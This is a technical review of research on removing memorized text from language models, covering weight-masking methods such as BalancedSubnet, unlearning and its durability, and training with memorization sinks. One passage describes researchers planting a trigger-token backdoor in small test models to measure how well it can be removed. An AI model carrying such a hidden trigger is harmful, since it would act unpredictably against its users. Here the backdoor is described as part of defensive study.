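In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorization. Eleven of them identify neurons or weights that seem responsible for recitation and set them to zero. BalancedSubnet was the most successful, and Merullo and colleagues later compared their curvature edit against it.

BalancedSubnet leaves the values of the remaining weights alone and learns only which ones to delete. Every weight gets a score, which starts at random. On each pass, the method temporarily zeroes a fixed number of weights with the largest absolute scores in each layer and runs the model on a mixture of memorized and other sequences. It then adjusts the scores, not the weights, to reduce

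$$J(s)=w\,L\big(x^{\text{other}};\,\theta\odot m(s)\big)-(1-w)\,L\big(x^{\text{mem}};\,\theta\odot m(s)\big).$$

Here *m*(*s*) is a mask with a zero for each deleted weight and a one for each remaining weight, and $\odot$ multiplies every weight by its mask entry. The number *w* sets how much the other text counts. The method trains this on-off choice much as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained their gates on attention heads.

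Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models using 505 passages published by Chang and colleagues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced 270 of them before the edit and 46 after BalancedSubnet. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 451 to 33. The table compares BalancedSubnet with Subnet, which is BalancedSubnet without the term for other text; Greedy, which deletes weights one at a time by gradient; and Slimming, which prunes neurons.

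| Method | 2.8B: recited | 2.8B: perplexity | 2.8B: time | 6.9B: recited | 6.9B: perplexity | 6.9B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 21.98 | | 89.3% | 19.46 | |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.22 | 2 seconds | 58.0% | 20.14 | 6 seconds |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.35 | 2.1 hours | 1.4% | 34.57 | 10.1 hours |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.08 | 3 minutes | 3.2% | 29.41 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.02 | 1.5 minutes | 6.5% | 22.73 | 4 minutes |

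In the 2.8B model, Subnet and BalancedSubnet both reduced recitation to about 9% or 10%, but Subnet raised perplexity by 37% and BalancedSubnet by only 5%. Subnet searches only for weights whose removal stops recitation, and evidently picks many that ordinary text needs. Because BalancedSubnet also protects ordinary text, it can find weights that matter much less to it, so the overlap between the weights needed for recitation and those needed for ordinary text is far from complete. BalancedSubnet did more damage to the larger model, raising its perplexity by 17%.

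Sakarvadia and colleagues also built small models, with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters, to test the methods on planted text. In one test, they randomly altered some tokens in 1,000 training sequences and checked whether the model reproduced the altered versions. In another, they planted a backdoor by training the model to repeat a single token after a trigger token. In a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia, BalancedSubnet removed the backdoor completely, but perplexity rose from 63.15 to 71.86. The other ten deletion methods left at least 93% of the backdoor in place.

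These comparisons somewhat favour BalancedSubnet because, on the small models, the researchers could try up to 72 combinations of settings for it but at most five for Greedy, and they reported the best run of each method. Later tests by Merullo and colleagues on OLMo-2 also showed that BalancedSubnet mostly suppresses text similar to the passages it was trained on.

Training the small models for five more passes on ordinary data, without the planted sequences, eliminated both the altered text and the backdoor and improved perplexity. This result is harder to reconcile with entanglement, because it shows that removal need not damage general ability. It is also consistent with the timing experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model lost passages that it had seen only in the first quarter of training. The extra training took about an hour for a model with 7.2 million parameters, compared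 with 93 seconds for BalancedSubnet on the altered text and 15 minutes on the backdoor. Several more passes over the training data would take far too much computation for a large model.

### Zeroing the weights that learned a passage

Eichin and colleagues used their decomposition of training steps to rank the weights of Pythia-1B by how much each had helped to lower the loss on the memorized passages. For a small step, the contribution of weight *i* is roughly

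$$I_i\;\propto\;-\frac{g_i^2}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $g_i$ is the passage's gradient for that weight and $\sqrt{v_i}$ is the typical size of the gradient that ordinary batches produce there. The most negative values mark weights that the passage pulls on strongly and that ordinary text pulls on weakly.

The score that Eichin and colleagues use includes a comparison with ordinary text, so the weights it ranks highest should be relatively safe to delete, for the same reason as the rarely used MLP directions in the curvature edit. Stoehr and colleagues instead select the weights with the largest gradients on the memorized passage. Their penalty for disturbing other text doesn't affect this selection because its gradient is zero at the start.

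Zeroing the highest-scoring 0.002% of the weights ended recitation of the 64 studied passages and had little effect on the control passages. When the researchers used only scores from the first 2,000 steps of training, they had to zero ten times as many weights to nearly eliminate recitation. So scores from the first 2% of training roughly identified the weights that matter for recall, and later training narrowed them down.

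They did not test the edited models with altered prompts. Zeroing a weight is a much larger change than moving it by 0.0001, so the deletion may well be more robust than fine-tuning was on GPT-Neo. But a passage could still survive in the remaining weights.

It would also be useful to know whether zeroing these weights stops the model from reproducing other memorized passages. If it does, the weights must be part of machinery that many passages share. If it doesn't, a developer would need to search for the relevant weights separately for each passage.

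### Whether later training restores the text

Developers often continue to train a model after an edit, so removed text also has to stay gone through later training. Klochkov tested whether it does on a version of Llama-2 7B that had memorized BBC news articles. The articles were published after Llama-2's release, so the model memorized them during additional training done for the MUSE benchmark, not during pre-training.

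MUSE scores verbatim memory and knowledge separately. To test verbatim memory, it gives the model the beginning of a passage and measures how much the model's continuation overlaps with the real one. To test knowledge, it asks the model questions about the articles. Both scores allow partial matches, so they are less strict than exact match length.

Klochkov used a method called mean teacher to make the model unlearn the articles. The penalty compares the changing model with a second copy that slowly follows it, rather than with the original, which lets the model move further from its starting point in small steps. Klochkov then trained the model on a general set of 300,000 instructions and answers, which was unlikely to contain anything from the articles.

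| Llama-2 7B | Verbatim score | Knowledge score | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| Trained without the articles to be forgotten | 21.8 | 33.1 | |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty | 0.0 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| After mean teacher unlearning | 12.3 | 40.2 | 33.2 |
| After instruction training on top | 14.3 | 58.1 | 40.8 |

Instruction training restored about three-quarters of the lost knowledge score but only about 5% of the lost verbatim score. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also returned to its original level. Unlearning had apparently damaged the model's ability to answer questions of any kind, and instruction training repaired it. The facts from the articles must have stayed in the weights, because the new training data did not supply them.

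The verbatim result is encouraging for removal, but the evidence is limited. Instruction training teaches a model to answer questions and gives it little practice in continuing news articles, so it may have been unlikely to revive the text. Klochkov used one set of 100 prompts and did not vary them. The starting scores of 12.3 and 40.2 differ from the 8.5 and 24.8 that Klochkov reports elsewhere for the same method, perhaps because the starting scores come from a run that stopped earlier. Klochkov cites other studies in which memorized material returned after training on a small part of the forgotten text, or after just rounding the weights to fewer digits.

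The row for gradient ascent shows that a lower score is not always better. A model that had never read the articles would still score 21.8 because its plausible guesses share some words with the real text, so a score of zero is a sign of broken output. Under another loss that also brought the score to zero, the model answered one prompt with a string of asterisks.

### Weights that stop recitation and weights that store text

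Stoehr and colleagues introduce sparse fine-tuning partly to check where recall is located, taking up Hase and colleagues' question of whether finding the weights behind a behaviour helps to edit it. A successful edit shows that changing the chosen weights is enough to stop recitation. It doesn't show that those weights hold the text, because recitation needs every step of the computation to go right. For example, deleting the matrix that turns the final state into token probabilities would stop all recitation, but that wouldn't show that the matrix holds the passages.

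A learned mask is even weaker evidence of where memorized text is stored, because choosing which weights to delete is itself a kind of training. Sakarvadia and colleagues adapted BalancedSubnet from a method by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks with random, untrained weights to perform a task just by choosing which weights to keep. The networks' ability therefore came from that choice. BalancedSubnet could likewise train Pythia to avoid certain passages while leaving the weights that store them in place.

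If a model still produces a passage under altered prompts after an attempt to remove it, the passage was never erased, but this doesn't show that recall and general ability are inseparable. A very small adjustment trained on one prompt could fail even if the model stored the passage in a few dedicated weights, because the adjustment might have missed those weights or changed them too little.

The stronger prediction from entanglement is that thorough removal always reduces general ability. The Pythia results partly support this, since Greedy removed the most text from both models and raised perplexity by 47% and 78%. In the small models, however, further training removed the planted text without reducing general ability. Altered tokens and backdoors don't help a model predict anything else, so it loses nothing by forgetting them. But a passage from a novel or a court notice consists of ordinary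 phrases that also occur elsewhere, and a model that predicts those phrases well will keep some of the passage even after thorough removal.

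## Training a model to store memorized text in separate neurons

In *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models* (2025), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan tested whether ordinary prose is harder to remove from a model than text unlike anything else in the training data. In their longer paper, *Memorization Sinks* (2025), they also changed the training procedure so that the model stores exact wording in neurons that a developer can switch off.

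### Ordinary stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model of about 344 million parameters, built like GPT-2 medium, on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. In one version of the data, 100 stories appeared 128 times each, alongside 20,000 stories that appeared once. In the other, they attached a string of random tokens, known as a canary, to each repeated story.

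The stories were repeated much more heavily than text in real training data. They made up 39% of the sequences, and each one appeared about once every 256 sequences, roughly 430 times the median rate for text that Pythia 6.9B had memorized.

The researchers then used two methods from the localization study by Chang and colleagues, neuron pruning and integrated gradients, to search for the neurons responsible. Integrated gradients scores neurons by their effect on the memorized text. The researchers switched off the highest-scoring neurons in every layer and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on unseen stories.

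Both methods weakened the model's memory of both kinds of text, but removing the ordinary stories hurt general prediction more. The gap was wider for integrated gradients, which removed the canaries very effectively and the stories much less so. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that training doesn't confine memorized text to particular neurons unless the text is highly atypical.

Their measure of forgetting may exaggerate the contrast. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model has a loss of about 10.8 per token on a random canary it hasn't memorized. On an unfamiliar children's story the loss might be 1.5. A rise of 1 would therefore mean the model had lost most of its memory of a story but little of its memory of a canary. Two search methods are also too few to show that no separate neurons exist. The curvature edit, for instance, worked on ordinary web passages by deleting weight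 directions instead of whole neurons.

Even so, the result helps explain why researchers disagree about localization. Several of the cleanest removals involved content with no general use, such as the random labels in the image classifier. Huang and colleagues found shuffled passages harder to memorize than ordinary ones, and here random strings were easier to remove. Both results make sense if a model can use its general language ability to reproduce ordinary prose but not random text. If so, an access key may be easier to remove than a page of a novel, though a similar string survived gradient ascent in GPT-Neo.

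### Why training might prefer shared storage

Ghosal and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a two-layer network that lacks an MLP's nonlinearity. The network can store a repeated example in a direction that no other example uses, or spread it over directions that already serve general prediction. From a suitable starting point, gradient descent with very small steps reaches the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, which is usually one that spreads the example.

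Suppose that storing the example takes a total change of 2. Putting all of it into a new direction adds 2² = 4 to the sum of squares. If three existing directions of strength 0.1 and one new direction share the change equally, each grows by 0.5, and the sum rises by only

$$3\,(0.6^2-0.1^2)+0.5^2=1.3 .$$

The argument assumes that both solutions are available and fit all the training data. It then proves that training won't end at the fully separate solution, but it doesn't show how much sharing there will be. A random string probably activates few of the general directions, so there would be less to share.

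### Restricting which neurons learn from repeated text

One remedy is to choose in advance which neurons may store repeated text. Ghosal and colleagues split the neurons of every MLP into two groups and let repeated stories update only one group and all other text update only the other. All the neurons still took part in every prediction.

This method failed in two ways. The model predicted unseen stories worse than an ordinary model, even with all its neurons switched on, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew during training.

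The second failure occurs because the general neurons learn in the presence of the others. If the memorization neurons push a prediction up on ordinary text, the general neurons learn to push it down, and they are wrong once the first push disappears. For a simplified network, Ghosal and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error:

$$\|f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\|\;\ge\;N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\,\|x\| .$$

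Here $f_d$ is the model without its memorization neurons, $\hat f$ is a model that never saw the repeated example, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, *N* is the number of training steps since that example, and *c* is the smallest similarity between training inputs. The researchers say their analysis predicts that dependence grows with more training. The bound grows only until *N* reaches about 1/$\gamma$, then shrinks, so it supports that prediction only up to that point.

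A later variant of gradient masking did better on a related problem, removing knowledge of a subject rather than exact wording. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that directing knowledge of biology into chosen weights gave a better trade-off than filtering biology out of a Wikipedia training set, though it used computing power somewhat less efficiently.

### How memorization sinks work

The sinks keep the reserved neurons but let every passage also update the shared ones. The idea comes from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), which describes image classifiers with a few neurons that switch on only for particular training examples. Switching those neurons off cut accuracy on deliberately mislabeled images from 99% to 3% on one dataset and from 100% to 0.1% on another.

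For text, the procedure is:

1. Divide the neurons of each MLP into a shared group and a pool of sinks. In the TinyStories model, 70% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer are shared, which leaves about 1,230 sinks.
2. Give every sequence an identifier. The small experiments numbered the stories, and the larger ones computed a hash (a short code) from a document's tokens.
3. Use the identifier to select some of the sinks at random, in a way that always gives the same selection for the same identifier. Selecting 30% worked best, or about 370 sinks per layer.
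4. Train on the sequence as usual, with the shared neurons and its selected sinks switched on and all other sinks off.
5. After training, switch off every sink.

Any two passages share about 30% of their sink neurons, so no passage has sinks to itself. The method works by reducing interference between passages. Suppose each exposure to a passage adds 1 unit of memory, and every other sequence erases 0.01 from the neurons it uses. If the passage returns after 100 other sequences, the neurons that every sequence uses have lost the whole unit. Each of the passage's sinks was active for only about 30 of those sequences, so it has lost 0.3 and kept 0.7.

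The sinks therefore build up the exact wording over repeated exposures. Once they predict the passage well, its loss is low, so training does little more to make the shared neurons memorize it. The shared neurons still learn general patterns, because they are active for every sequence and many sequences reinforce those patterns. Selecting sinks at random also keeps the shared neurons from depending on any fixed set of them.

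Ghosal and colleagues tested part of this account by repeating a single story every 40 steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on that story repeatedly fell and rose by large amounts. In a model with sinks, the swings were smaller later in training and the loss stayed lower.

### What remains after removal

In the TinyStories experiment, an ordinary model reached a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With its sinks switched off, the model trained with sinks had a loss on those stories about 66% as high as that of a model that had not memorized them. Its loss on unseen stories was about the same as the ordinary model's and lower than that of a model trained without the repeats. Sinks also gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than either method of finding neurons after training.

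The comparison already accounts for the capacity lost by removing the sinks, which make up about 60 million weights, or 18% of the model. Smaller models lost more general ability than larger ones. Generating the selections adds some computation during training, but Ghosal and colleagues don't report how much.

A loss at 66% of the normal level means some memory remains in the shared neurons. If the normal loss were 1.5, the model would give the correct token a typical probability of 37%, compared with 22% for a model without the memory. It would be very unlikely to recite 50 tokens in a row. But the loss is an average, so the model could still recite a few stories word for word. The researchers report loss but don't count recited passages.

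They also trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly general web text with a small set of repeated TinyStories. Ordinary training left the loss on the repeated stories about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap. On unseen stories, the models with sinks did at least as well as models that saw each story once, so they kept the benefit of the repetition.

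These results show that developers can train a model to keep exact wording separate from general skill. They count against the strongest form of entanglement, in which the two could never be separated, but they don't show that ordinary training separates them. In the same experiments, the two search methods found no neurons dedicated to memorized text in the ordinary model.

That finding seems to conflict with the work of Eichin and colleagues, who stopped an ordinary Pythia-1B from reciting text by zeroing only 0.002% of its weights. But stopping recitation may take far fewer weights than storing the text. *LACUNA* (2026) describes models of 1 and 7 billion parameters that were restricted to storing planted personal details in a chosen part of their weights. At 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the details to a usable degree. At 5% both did, though less well than without the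 restriction. That share is 2,500 times the one Eichin and colleagues zeroed, though the texts and models differ.

### Recognizing repeated text

The method relies on every copy of a passage activating the same sinks. To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sometimes gave repeated stories the wrong identifier. Error rates of up to 10% did little harm, but at 50% the sinks isolated the text less well.

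Real data would produce such errors constantly. A document's hash changes when one character changes, so two copies of a psalm with different punctuation would get unrelated sinks. A software licence that appears in thousands of programs would also get different sinks in each one. The shared neurons would be trained on the licence every time, while each set of sinks would be trained on it only once or a few times. Recited text of this kind makes up most of what the Pythia models memorize, and hashing whole documents would isolate it poorly.

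Cooper and colleagues argue that near-duplicates are functionally part of the training data, so a model that completes one word for word has memorized it. On that view, training with sinks requires grouping near-copies beforehand. Looser grouping has a drawback, because a model also needs text that many documents share to learn general patterns.

### Switching off a single source

The first version removes all memorized text at once. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each source its own selection of sinks, so that a developer could remove one source and keep the rest. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of the roughly six million articles as a source. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks.

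To use the model, a developer switches on the sinks of the article closest to the prompt. To remove an article, the researchers switched on the sinks of the next-closest article instead. They compared the probabilities of the correct answer and plausible wrong ones. The model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept facts that other articles also mention. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Two methods that unlearn by further training damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

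A second model was trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books treated as one source. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, its loss on the books matched that of a model retrained without them. A search for unusual prompts that would make it output the text did no better than the same search on the retrained model. Fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster than it taught the rest to the retrained model. The same fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within ten steps. This is a better test of removal than the one in the 2025 study.

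The experiment is weaker evidence about long recitations. Given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive, were proud", the model with the sinks on continued with "members of Hogwarts" and invented dialogue. In that example, it had learned the characters and setting but not the sentence. The lower loss shows that the sinks held something specific to the books, but a model that recites whole pages would be a harder case.

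It is also unclear how much sinks hurt performance. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 56.0% with sinks and 55.5% for an ordinary model with the same number of weights. But these models had little general ability to lose. On one of the benchmarks, Winogrande, they scored 53% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Prompts that draw on several sources are also a problem, because the model switches on the sinks for only one of them.

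Permanently removing an article is harder than switching it off. Zeroing one article's 100 sinks deletes 1.25% of the pool, which does little damage. After 100 articles with randomly selected sinks, about 72% of the pool would be gone, along with most of what the other articles had stored there. A developer with many removal requests would have to leave the weights in place and stop selecting those sinks. Anyone with the weights and the rule that generates the selections could switch the sinks back on, so a court that asks whether the model contains the text might not accept this as removal.

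Ghosal and colleagues have tested sinks only in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and not through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. A different method, the goldfish loss, has prevented exact recall in much larger models. It leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to predict them from that passage. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained this way. For texts that appeared between 1 and 128 times in training, the overlap between the models' continuations and the real ones stayed at about 0.18, the same as for books they had not seen. But because the goldfish loss keeps exact recall from forming, developers can't turn recall on for texts that a model should quote accurately, such as statutes.
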